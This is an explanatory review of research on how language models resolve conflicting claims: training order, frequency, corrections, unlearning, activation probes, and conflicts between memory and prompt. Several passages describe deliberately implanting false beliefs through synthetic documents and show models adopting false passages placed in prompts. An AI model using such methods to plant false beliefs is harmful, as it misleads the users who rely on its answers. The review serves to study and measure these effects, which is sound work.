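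About a quarter of the way through training on the misleading posts, the models gave the figure 183 in 22 of 48 replies to questions about the number charged. By the end, they gave it in only 3. The figure that most often replaced it was 133, still far above the true count of 24, so counting only replies of 183 would make the models appear to have improved. The experimenters also checked each reply against thresholds of 50 and 100. Replies fell on the wrong side in 78 of 96 checks at the earlier point and 86 at the end. Errors also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68, so part of the increase was unrelated to the posts.

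Models sometimes repeated the claim about arson arrests without the figure of 183. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, models trained on the misleading posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133.

A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately:

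| Number in the training passages | Wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrested for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrested for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each percentage comes from only 12 answers, but models clearly learned the arrest story from the wording, with or without the inflated number. A correction that changed 183 to 24 but kept the word "arrested" would probably fail to remove that story. Models trained on the corrected posts often described the charges properly but wrongly gave the number as 14. These models saw the corrected posts instead of the misleading ones, so the experiment shows which parts of a claim a correction has to address, but not whether a correction works on a model that has already learned the falsehood.

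### When later text denies the claim

Fact-checkers usually have to repeat a false claim to deny it, and next-token training on the denial may reinforce the claim. Training on the sentence "Ruth Amsel does not work at firm C" raises the probability of "firm C" after "Ruth Amsel does not work at". If the model processes the two prompts similarly, the probability of "firm C" also rises after "Ruth Amsel works at". The wording "Ruth Amsel works at firm B, not firm C" should be safer, because the model has to predict the true name first.

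The closest experiment comes from Slocum and colleagues, who put a disclaimer at the top of every invented document. The short version said that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claim and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both versions weakened the model's belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The model could understand the disclaimers, since it readily answered that the documents were false when the experimenters showed them to it and asked whether they were trustworthy.

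Part of the reason may be that the disclaimer stood above every document about the claim, so it did not help the model predict which value would follow, just as a year helps little in a chronological stretch of biographies. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' source markers did have an effect, but in that study, other examples had shown the model which marker went with wrong definitions. On this reasoning, a label such as "retracted" would work better if the corpus also showed, for many other claims, that the labelled version was wrong.

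One kind of label did prevent the belief. The experimenters trained the model on invented conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a list of false facts was true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it no longer treated the claims as true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The argument about constant labels cannot explain this result, because the instruction was as constant as the disclaimers. The same kind of instruction at the top of a document, rather than a conversation, weakened belief but did not always prevent it.

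Unlike a newspaper's correction, which typically mentions the error once and devotes the rest to the truth, each of these documents followed one warning with several hundred words supporting the false claim. The disclaimers also arrived together with the claim, not after the model had learned it. The experiment is good evidence that a warning does not cancel the effect of the text that follows it. It leaves open whether a short denial late in training would weaken or reinforce the model's belief in the misprint about Ruth Amsel.

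### What a correction has to overcome

A claim that appeared often in the training data is harder to remove. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested this with *machine unlearning*, which trains a model to stop giving an answer without necessarily teaching it another. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 10,000 invented people, repeating one group's biographies ten times as often as the rest. Then they used questions and answers to make the models unlearn particular facts.

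When tested with questions, unlearning the employers seemed equally effective for both groups, with the smallest model's scores falling below 20%. But when the experimenters gave that model the start of a biography to complete, it scored about 20 points higher for the people it had seen more often. Larger models retained even more of this knowledge while failing the questions. Krishnan and colleagues found the same pattern in OLMo 7B for real capitals and book authors, comparing facts whose frequencies in the pretraining corpus differed at least a hundredfold. Common facts differ from rare ones in other ways too, so the invented biographies are better evidence for the effect of frequency. Frequency is not the only factor, since Zhao and Zhu's date-ordered models lost old values in fewer updates than their shuffled ones.

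A model also has to see the correction enough times to learn it. Slocum and colleagues found that a model typically began to adopt a new claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and that less plausible claims took more. Those figures come from one way of fine-tuning a large model and are not a general threshold. Still, a newspaper usually prints a correction only once, and the corpus may not include it.

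Training a model to forget a claim using one form of question may leave its answers to other forms largely unchanged. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) collected claims from papers in a pretraining corpus, including 91 papers that journals later retracted. They wrote several types of question about each claim, split them into two sets, and trained models to forget the answers to only one set. With one common method, Olmo 3 7B's exact answers on the retracted claims fell from 88% to 45% on the questions used for unlearning, but only from 85% to 78% on the others.

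Another method did make Llama 3 8B fail both sets, but the model's score on a general knowledge test dropped from 65% to 51%. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress particular forms of a claim. Unlearning is harsher than correction because it gives the model no true value to replace the false one. But the capitals experiment shows that correction can also miss other forms of a claim, since the model got the sentences that Tian and Rizoiu corrected right but failed the yes-or-no questions.

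Varied training text may help a correction displace a false claim. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the model's use of the claim in indirect reasoning. The claims they implanted were false, but the method doesn't depend on that. A correction about Ruth Amsel's employer should therefore do more if it appears in a staff directory, a conference programme and a news report than if the same sentence appears in forty places.

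Lastly, a correction's effect depends on whether the model ever learned the true claim. Most of the experiments with true statements restored facts such as the capital of France, which the models had known since pretraining. Churina and colleagues' models also retained many familiar facts when half of the new text contradicted them. A model has no such earlier knowledge of an obscure person. If four pages were too few for the model to learn that Ruth Amsel works at firm B, then making "firm C" a less likely answer will only lead to some other wrong answer, and the correction has to teach the model her employer from scratch.

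## What activations reveal about competing claims and training order

A model that answers "firm B" after a correction may no longer store the misprint, "firm C", or it may still store it but assign a higher probability to "firm B". To find out which, researchers examine the probabilities the model assigns to statements it no longer gives as answers. They also examine its *activations*, the numbers each layer computes when the model predicts the next token from the prompt.

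### Facts that outlast the answers

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on twenty invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. When the training text only repeated each fact as a plain statement, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts. Yet it still assigned many of the statements a higher probability than before training. In the 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, the statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability gain from learning it.

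Accuracy on a fact depended more on the later training than on how the model had learned the fact. Accuracy on an earlier fact was about 8% after the model learned ten more facts by repetition, and about 46% after it learned the same ten from varied examples. This fits the evidence from Palit and colleagues that new facts can hide old ones without erasing them.

In neither study did the later facts contradict the earlier ones, so these results don't show whether a claim survives competition from a rival.

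### Two universities for one person

Pham and colleagues looked inside a model for both values of a contradictory claim. Their training set described 2,000 invented people. Half had one biography, and the other half also had a second that gave a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. Each invented university or employer name began with a different token, so a single token showed which value the model was about to give.

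They continued pretraining four models on these biographies and also trained a clean version of each model without the contradictory biographies. The models trained on both values gave the contradictory one for roughly half of the 1,000 people, as expected if neither had an advantage.

Pham and colleagues traced the two values through the network with the *logit lens*, which decodes an intermediate layer's activations as if the network ended there. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, uncertainty about the next token fell at the same rate in both versions until layer 40. It then kept falling towards zero in the clean model, but in the model with two values it rose towards 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two tokens. The other three models showed a similar pattern. The conflict therefore seems to surface in the last few layers, although the logit lens is less reliable in early layers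 and could miss an earlier conflict.

Next, they tried to switch the answer by changing *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. For each person, they found the 30 heads that contributed most to the winning value and the 30 that contributed most to the losing one. They then compared three interventions:

- Ablation sets the output of the heads that favour the winning value to zero.
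- Cross-model patching replaces the output of those heads with the corresponding output from the clean model, which learned only the losing value.
- Amplification runs the model again with the output of the heads that favour the losing value multiplied by five.

The table shows how often each intervention switched the answer. The experimenters took real facts from an existing dataset and created conflicts by replacing the original value with a false one in copies of the text.

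| Model | Invented people: ablation | Patching | Amplification | Real facts: ablation | Patching | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 64.6% | 68.1% | 96.0% | 43.4% | 47.8% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 80.5% | 91.5% | 46.2% | 52.6% | 57.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 47.6% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 51.6% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.5% | 92.1% | 83.9% | 33.1% | 35.4% | 48.3% |

Changing selected heads worked better than changing a whole attention layer. Even at the best layer, cross-model patching switched only 21% to 67% of answers about invented people and 14% to 43% of answers about real facts.

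Ablation gives the best evidence that the losing value is still stored, because it adds nothing to the model. The experimenters did not ablate heads that supported both values. Ablating the remaining 7 to 14 heads per person switched 67% to 99% of answers about invented people to the losing value. The training set contained 25 universities and 32 employers, so a random replacement would rarely have matched the person's other biography.

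Patching is weaker evidence because it copies in activations from a model trained only on the losing value. Amplification selects heads that support a particular answer and strengthens them, which might work even for a university that neither biography mentioned. Testing it on such a university would be a useful control.

The interventions were usually less successful on real facts, and fewer heads supported only one value. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because these values had already appeared in the models' pretraining data, in amounts the experimenters could not control.

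They also looked for a general mechanism for resolving conflicts by patching only the heads that were among the strongest contributors for at least half of the people or facts. This switched 5% to 52% of answers about invented people and 3% to 29% of answers about real facts. These modest results suggest that the models have no dedicated component for choosing between claims. More likely, a different set of heads retrieves each value, and the stronger signal determines the answer. A more thorough search could still find a shared mechanism, particularly because the interventions did not change the feed-forward layers.

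If this account is right, a model that answers "firm A" could still have a usable record of firm B. But Pham and colleagues did not vary the order of the biographies, so their results don't show whether that record would survive if all the firm A pages came later.

### Reading training order from activations

If a model stores both claims, it might also store which one it learned later. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for a signal of training order. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with random aliases, so that the model could not use what it had already learned about them. They then wrote questions and answers such as "When was sjdhf born?" and "1st century BC". They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, for five epochs each.

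Afterwards, they gave the model a new kind of question about each alias, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations. The activations at one layer and token are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. A group's *centroid* is the average of its points.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues drew an axis from the last group's centroid to the first group's. The other four groups fell between them in exactly the order of training, although the choice of axis only guaranteed that the first and last groups would be at opposite ends. An axis based only on the fifth and sixth groups also put the four earlier groups in the right order. Across four fine-tuning runs with different aliases, the centroids formed roughly parallel lines, which suggests that this direction already existed in the pretrained model.

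Groups can have different averages and still overlap heavily, so the experimenters also trained probes to predict which of two groups an alias came from. Each probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies every activation by a weight and turns the sum into a probability. The experimenters trained each probe on 80% of the aliases and tested it on the rest. Probes distinguished the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Groups from neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially if both stages came early.

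When the experimenters trained a model on all six groups mixed together from the start, probe accuracy dropped to 50%, so the probes' earlier success did not come from an accidental difference between the groups. The main result also held in Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With LoRA fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was about 85%.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained in two stages to identify which stage an alias came from. It was correct for 79.8% of the aliases held out from this fine-tuning. The model can therefore be trained to use the signal, but this doesn't show that it uses the signal when answering ordinary questions.

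To find out what the signal measures, the experimenters added a seventh training stage that repeated one of the six groups. That group's centroid moved to the most recent end of the axis, so the signal does not record when the model first saw a person. Groups originally trained after the repeated one sometimes moved with it, and their order reversed. Training a group for 15 epochs instead of five also moved it towards the recent end.

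They then trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six groups mixed together. Probe accuracy for the first and last groups fell to about 63%, with most of the drop in the first few epochs. By the end, the model had seen every group equally recently, so time since last exposure cannot fully explain the signal. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the signal persisted because the training objective created no pressure to remove it.

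### Whether the signal is just confidence

Models often predict recently learned text better, so the probes might have been detecting confidence rather than training order. They might also have been detecting differences in the overall size of the activations. To test these explanations, Krasheninnikov and colleagues calculated six statistics of the activations, including their length and largest value, and seven statistics of the model's scores for possible next tokens, including their entropy.

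They sorted the aliases into bins according to all six activation statistics at once, then removed aliases until each bin contained equal numbers from the early and late stages. They did the same separately for the seven score statistics. If either set explained the signal, a probe trained on the balanced aliases should have done little better than guessing. Instead, at eight of the last ten token positions, balancing reduced accuracy no more than removing the same number of aliases at random.

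They also sampled 20 continuations at each position and balanced for measures of how uncertain and varied these were. At most positions, balancing lowered accuracy by several percentage points, but a strong signal remained. Confidence may contribute to the result, but these measures do not account for most of it.

*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* offers a related explanation. In the same Llama model, activations at one token could be used to estimate the score the model had just given that token, with R² above 0.6 in most of the later layers. If the model predicts recent material more accurately, a probe could use this record of accuracy to infer training order. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced the probabilities of preceding tokens, and this had almost no effect at most positions.

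There is also evidence that ordinary pretraining leaves a signal of training order, but it comes from output probabilities rather than activations. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, explains a test that he and others developed to tell whether one model derives from another. The test correlates the order of one model's training documents with the probabilities the other model gives them. Earlier documents leave a fainter trace, and the test can work even after someone fine-tunes the copied model.

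Pythia's developers had found that memorised sequences were not concentrated near the start or end of training. Potts thinks they probably missed the smaller differences in probability because they counted only word-for-word reproduction. But the test combines evidence from many documents and measures memory for their wording, so it cannot show that a model knows which of two particular claims came later.

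### A person is easier to date than a claim

The signal in *Fresh in Memory* mostly reflects when the model learned about a person. Both claims about Ruth Amsel's employer concern the same person, so knowing how recently the model saw her name would not reveal which claim came later in training.

In one of the study's smaller experiments, which is closer to her case, Krasheninnikov and colleagues included every person in both training stages but used different questions in each. A model might learn someone's birth date in one stage and occupation in the other. Probes identified which stage a question came from with only about 60% accuracy, and this weaker signal disappeared after mixed training.

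Even these questions did not contradict each other, and all the training was fine-tuning on a narrow kind of text. The study provides good evidence that training order leaves a readable trace in activations, but no evidence that models use the trace to choose between conflicting claims.

### How frequency affects the way a model stores facts

Activations also contain information about frequency. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how models get from a subject to an answer, such as from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet". This normally involves many nonlinear steps. For some relations, however, a single linear formula gives a good approximation for most subjects:

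o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the subject's activation in a middle layer and o is the final activation, which the model decodes into an answer. The matrix W and vector b are the same for every subject in the relation. The experimenters estimated them from eight examples, then used the formula to edit a subject's activation so that the model would give a different answer. For example, they might try to make it say that Miles Davis plays the guitar.

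Across relations, the success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subjects and answers appeared together in the training data. Average success exceeded 90% above a threshold of 1,097 joint appearances for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo 7B and 4,447 for OLMo 1B. Relations that had passed the threshold usually had a good linear formula even at an early checkpoint, so the number of appearances seemed to matter more than the stage of training.

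These thresholds are averages for whole relations, and a model can know a fact without representing it this way. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. Each star had appeared with its constellation about 21 times on average. The four firm B pages could therefore be enough for a model to learn Ruth Amsel's new employer, even if they are too few to produce a reliable linear formula.

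Merullo and colleagues also used how well the linear formula worked to estimate how often an answer appeared in the training data. For relations not used to fit the estimator, the estimate was within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Estimates based only on the model's probabilities and accuracy were that close about 30 percentage points less often. Internal measurements can reveal differences in exposure that the model's answers do not show.

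The study did not include contradictory claims. Comparing checkpoints also cannot show whether the later of two equally frequent claims has an advantage, because it does not vary their order.

### Why a truth probe may follow the majority

Probes can often separate true statements from false ones using a single direction in a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues used such probes when testing implanted claims. However, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes the "truth" in these results as consistency with the majority of training examples.

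They trained small networks on sequences that each contained two facts, such as a country's capital followed by a person's nationality. In a proportion ρ of the sequences, both facts were correct. In the rest, the experimenters replaced both answers with random ones. A model that notices an error in the first fact can therefore predict that the second will be unreliable too. When there are many possible answers, detecting errors reduces the average loss by approximately

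H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per sequence. The saving is 1 bit if half the sequences are correct, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are.

When 99% of sequences were correct, the network memorised the usual answers within about 1,000 batches but began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500. The experimenters explained how this separation could arise in a simplified network. When the answer in the text matches the memorised one, parts of their activations cancel, leaving a shorter vector. Normalisation then enlarges what remains, which makes the network more confident about the next answer. If the answers do not match, less cancels and the network is less confident.

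Earlier errors also affected Llama 3 8B, making the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable after two false statements than after true ones. Adding the difference between the average activations for true and false statements tended to make the correct answer more probable again. This shows that this direction can affect answers, but not that Llama developed it in the same way as the small network.

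The explanation also assumes that false statements tend to appear together. In a collection of news articles, events labelled as certainly false appeared in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But this label also covers events correctly described in an article as not having happened, so the result is only indirect evidence about false statements.

A truth probe could therefore give the wrong answer about Ruth Amsel, because most pages about her name firm A and the model may represent that claim as true even after she has moved. Ravfogel and colleagues used random errors, so no single wrong answer was as common as the correct one. Their experiment does not show how two equally common claims would affect the truth direction, or whether it would change if one of them appeared later.

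### How to test whether recency affects the choice

Studies of a model's internals can show that it still stores a claim it no longer gives as an answer, and that its activations contain information about training order. An experimenter would need to combine these two kinds of study to test whether information about training order affects how the model chooses between competing claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that future work examine contradictory statements from different training stages.

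The experimenter could invent several thousand people with two employers each and present the employers in separate stages of training. Half the people would have firm A first and half firm B first, with the same sentence templates in both stages. With equal exposures, the model would probably assign the later claim a higher probability, so a probe that seemed to detect recency could be detecting that difference in probability instead. The experimenter could avoid this by giving the earlier claim extra exposures until the model chose each claim about half the time.

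The next step would be to train a probe on statements of both claims and test whether it could identify which claim came later in training, using people left out of the probe's own training data. If it could, the experimenter could ask the model, "Does Ruth Amsel work at firm A or firm B?" and shift the activations at one firm's name towards the recent end of the probe's axis. The experimenter would have to vary the order of the firms in the question and, as controls, apply shifts of the same size along random directions and a confidence direction.

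If the model consistently became more likely to choose the shifted firm, and the controls had little effect, this would be strong evidence that the recency signal can influence its choice. Removing the signal without otherwise changing the activations would then test whether the model normally relies on it. If neither intervention changed the answer, the model might favor the later claim simply because that claim is more strongly associated with the person. But the model could also be using a different record of training order that the probe did not detect.

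## How released models answer when sources disagree or facts have changed

Few developers publish the order of their training data. If a released model answers that Ruth Amsel works at firm A, the pages naming firm A may have come last in training, or there may have been more of them. The four firm B pages may also be missing from the corpus, or post-training may have changed how the model answers questions of this kind. The answer would look the same in every case, so tests of finished models can rarely show that training order was the reason. They can measure how often models give outdated or false claims, and can sometimes show that a model also learned the newer claim.

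### Conflicts in memory and conflicts in the prompt

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) takes three types of *knowledge conflict* from an earlier survey. A conflict *within memory* arises when a model's training data contains inconsistent claims about the same fact. In a conflict *between memory and prompt*, a document in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In a conflict *between documents*, two documents in the prompt contradict each other.

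Pretraining order is directly relevant only to conflicts within memory, where both claims come from training. If a user pastes a firm B page into the prompt and the model switches from "firm A" to "firm B", it has favored a claim in the prompt over one it learned in training. If the user pastes in a page for each firm, the model can answer without having learned anything about Amsel.

Two benchmarks from 2024, ClashEval and WikiContradict, put at least one of the competing claims in the prompt. According to *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), ClashEval tests whether a wrong document overrides a correct answer from memory and whether a correct document corrects a wrong one. WikiContradict gives the model Wikipedia passages that contradict each other. ConflictBank, also from 2024, covers conflicts within the model's memory as well as conflicts with the prompt.

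One FutureBench item tests a model's memory against a document. The question is whom Joe Biden nominated to lead the US health department in December 2020, and the accompanying passage falsely names Julian Castro. OpenAI's o4-mini gave the right name without the passage, and also with it when the prompt allowed the model to use its own knowledge. When the prompt told it to check the passage and then either answer from it or abstain, it named Castro.

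The DynamicQA dataset comes closest to addressing the question of pretraining order. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), it contains facts that never change, facts that change over time, and disputed facts. To detect conflict within a model's memory, the experimenters measured *semantic entropy* by sampling several answers to one question, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating the entropy across the groups. A model whose answers are split between firm A and firm B scores high, but so does one that guesses because it has no information about Amsel, and the score doesn't show which claim came later in training.

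The experimenters then added documents that contradicted the model. Facts that often change were harder to overturn this way than facts that never change, which Augenstein calls counter-intuitive. The model's uncertainty about what it remembers doesn't explain the pattern, since Jeripity Venkata reports almost no correlation (0.003) between semantic entropy, a measure of that uncertainty, and resistance to the document.

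### A document can hide what a model has learned

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. When one contradicting sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the answer in that sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models had given their own answers earlier in the conversation.

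In that second condition, GPT-5.5 followed the sentence on 94.6% of questions about the least viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71.0% of those about the most viewed. If page views are a fair measure of how often the model saw a subject in training, this fits a frequency effect. The models did not always abandon a correct answer, since without the sentence GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%.

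The instruction affected the models' answers more than anything else. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to use only the document or to rely on their own knowledge. When told to use only the document, every model that chose between the two values chose the document's. When told to rely on their own knowledge, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the document's value 6% to 12% of the time, while Llama 4 Maverick chose it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

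Lai and Huang found that a prompt meant to make models more careful can make them adopt more false claims. They gave models false passages about events from before their cutoffs. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time when the prompt allowed it to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and 74.8% of the time when the prompt told it to check the passage and then answer from it or abstain. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 33.9% to 87.0%. A test on more recent events suggests that the increase came from giving the passage priority, since doing so without asking for a check raised the rate further. Warning the models that passages might mislead and telling them to put their own knowledge first restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced, so the models had kept those correct claims.

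Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, found the same with Qwen3.5-35B. They selected questions that the model could answer correctly on its own and added wrong facts to the prompt. Although the model was free to use its own knowledge, it answered only 8.2% of these questions correctly. When they had the model write down what it knew before answering, and gave those notes to their answering system, accuracy rose to 67.0%. An experimenter testing which of two training claims a model favours should therefore start with no document in the prompt.

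### When two documents disagree

Search tools often put contradictory pages into one prompt. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected Google results for 458 questions likely to produce disagreement, and had annotators label the cause. Three results for one question, how many countries have recognised same-sex marriage, gave 37, 38 and 35. A model should answer that question with the most recent figure, but should summarise both sides neutrally when researchers disagree. Models often failed to match their response to the kind of disagreement, but did better when the prompt told them to reason about it first.

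Outdated information caused the conflict in 62 cases and misinformation in only five. Cattan and colleagues think search engines filter out much of the misinformation. A training corpus has no such filter unless its developers build one, so false claims may be more common there.

Many models don't mention that sources disagree. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the experimenters hid two conflicting statements in texts of about 1,000 words and asked models for a name. The models nearly always gave one name without mentioning the other. The instruction to answer with only a name encouraged this, but even without it, the models didn't mention most conflicts.

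*Whose Facts Win?* tested whether naming a source affects which claim a model favours. The experimenters gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and organisations, with one differing value in each pair. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much each attribution changed the probability of an answer, showing every pair in both orders. Overall, the models favoured government sources most, followed by newspapers, with private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. Because all the sources were invented, the models must have learned a general preference during training, much as models in the biography experiments came to favour newspaper style.

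Repetition reversed that preference. A government source supplied one table and a social media user supplied the other. When the experimenters showed the social media table twice under the same username, all 13 models favoured it, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Naming two social media users above a single copy shifted preference by only 6 points, so the models responded far more to repeated text than to the number of users named. An instruction to ignore repetition weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it.

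This resembles the frequency effect in training but is not evidence for it, because adding a second copy to a prompt does not change the model's parameters.

### Why order in a prompt works differently

The order of text within a prompt also affects answers, sometimes favoring later text and sometimes earlier text. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models were generally better at choosing the most recent source when it came later in the prompt, although Gemma models did well in either order. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models given conflicting evidence were less likely to change their answer if the evidence supporting it came first.

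In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) traced both effects to causes unrelated to when a model learned a fact. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on random lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to repeat the whole list, in any order, tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to repeat only the last few items recalled the end best. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

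The recency effect matches what the second task rewarded. The primacy effect needs more explanation, because the first task rewarded every position equally. One likely cause is that these models read in one direction, so each token can draw only on earlier tokens, and the first items are available to all that follow. A recurrent network, which also reads in one direction, showed the same primacy effect, but T5, whose encoder reads the whole list at once, did not. *Attention sinks* also contribute. These are attention heads that give much of their weight to the first few tokens, even when those tokens carry little meaning. Disrupting them removed the primacy effect without hurting performance on the task about the last few items.

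Order effects in training depend on the learning rate and the amount of later text, but neither applies when a model reads a prompt. A model could therefore favour the last document in its prompt and still favour the claim it learned first in training.

### Answers from before the cutoff

Evidence about conflict within a model's memory comes mainly from facts that have changed. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. When they asked Llama 2 70B these questions without naming a year, its answers best matched those for 2019, although its cutoff was September 2022.

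They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions with answers for 2022. They chose 5,000 questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so that it would learn which year to answer for rather than new facts. On questions from other Wikipedia pages, still with no year in the prompt, its score for 2022 rose by up to 62%. When they fine-tuned it on answers for 2010 instead, its score for that year rose to as much as 2.8 times what it had been.

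The model therefore gave 2019 answers partly by default, even though it had learned at least some newer claims. A small amount of text at the end of training moved it towards newer values even for facts that the text never mentioned. So if a released model names firm B, its developers may have taught it to prefer recent answers in general, and firm B's pages need not have come last.

In their Wikipedia tests, Cheng and colleagues defined a model's *effective cutoff* for a source as the date of the version it predicts best. This date was often years before the reported cutoff because new web crawls contained old copies of articles. Falcon-RW had no pages from Wikipedia's own site in its corpus, but it still best predicted versions from around January 2020 because other websites had copied the articles.

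Newspaper articles are a useful comparison because publishers seldom revise them, so few rival versions exist. On articles from *The New York Times*, models trained on the Pile began to do worse in early 2020, when their web data ended. The lag appeared where old and new versions of the same text both circulated, which supports the explanation based on repeated copies.

Newer models show the same lag. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied Cheng and colleagues' test to models whose data ran to December 2023. The test dated Llama 3.1 8B to May 2019, 55 months too early, and Llama 3.2 1B to November 2020, 37 months too early. Its Wikipedia versions stop in April 2023, so it could not have given the true date, but that explains only eight months of each gap. The test based on verb tense put both models in 2022. Across 13 models, it missed the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, compared with 2.71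 years for the Wikipedia test. A single model can therefore best match an old version of Wikipedia while its use of verb tense points to a later year, so no one date describes everything it has learned.

Another approach is to ask about news events that nobody could have predicted. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 such questions covering 2021 to 2025 to find dates at which a model's score dropped. Grok 4 did well until late 2024, close to its declared cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice. It averaged 1.25 out of 2 before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may correspond to separate training stages, with less text about the later period.

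If so, an outsider could learn something about training order from the answers alone. However, Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models also first drop in the last week of February 2023, within days of Claude. Four companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage on the same date. A shared cause seems more plausible, such as a change in the web text available to all of them or harder questions from that point on. Claude also declined to answer more often in the middle period (46.8%, compared with 28.7% before), so part of its drop may reflect caution rather than missing knowledge.

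Medical guidelines allow a direct comparison of an old claim with a new one. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 questions about recommendations that had changed. Each offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two that were never in the guideline, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and one of the other two 2.9%. Most of its wrong recommendations were therefore stale rather than invented, in the terms of *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*.

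Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden fall at the models' cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because older guidelines have had more time to accumulate citations. Kyutai found a similar decline when it tested released models on changing facts. But when Guan and colleagues asked for the older recommendation by changing the year in the question, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of what it had been for the current one. If the models generally preferred whichever claim appeared first, they would have been more accurate on the older recommendation.

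### Corrections that never reach the corpus

A model cannot learn a correction that its training data leaves out. In a preregistered study, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) looked for such gaps. The European Union corrects errors in its laws by publishing a separate notice, and the original text stays available. For example, the French version of a directive on drivers' working time required companies to keep records for at least one year, and a notice corrected this to two years.

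Gracia searched EurlexResources, a dataset of EU law for training language models, for passages that the EU had later corrected. The dataset still contained the erroneous text for 1,989 (95.5%) of the 2,082 corrections that the search could test. The original search rule failed its accuracy check, so this figure relies on a revised rule that passed. In a random sample of 100 errors, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the law.

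Other datasets had similar gaps. At least 124 of 1,764 corrected errors also appeared on ordinary web pages in FineWeb-2, mostly on sites not run by the EU. peS2o, a corpus of scientific papers, contained about 12,200 retracted papers, and for 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction.

Gracia then asked five open models 59 questions whose answers differed between the original and corrected laws. The models gave neither version in 57% of their answers. Of the 127 answers that matched one version, 57 (45%) matched the erroneous one. With so few questions, the plausible range for that share is 31% to 60%, so the models may have done no better than choosing between the two at random.

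To see whether they could recognise the valid text, Gracia showed them both versions:

| What the prompt contained | How often the models chose the corrected text |
|---|---|
| Both passages, without labels | 53.4% |
| Both passages and the name of the law | 53.4% |
| Both passages, each with its date and marked as the original or the correction | 92.9% |

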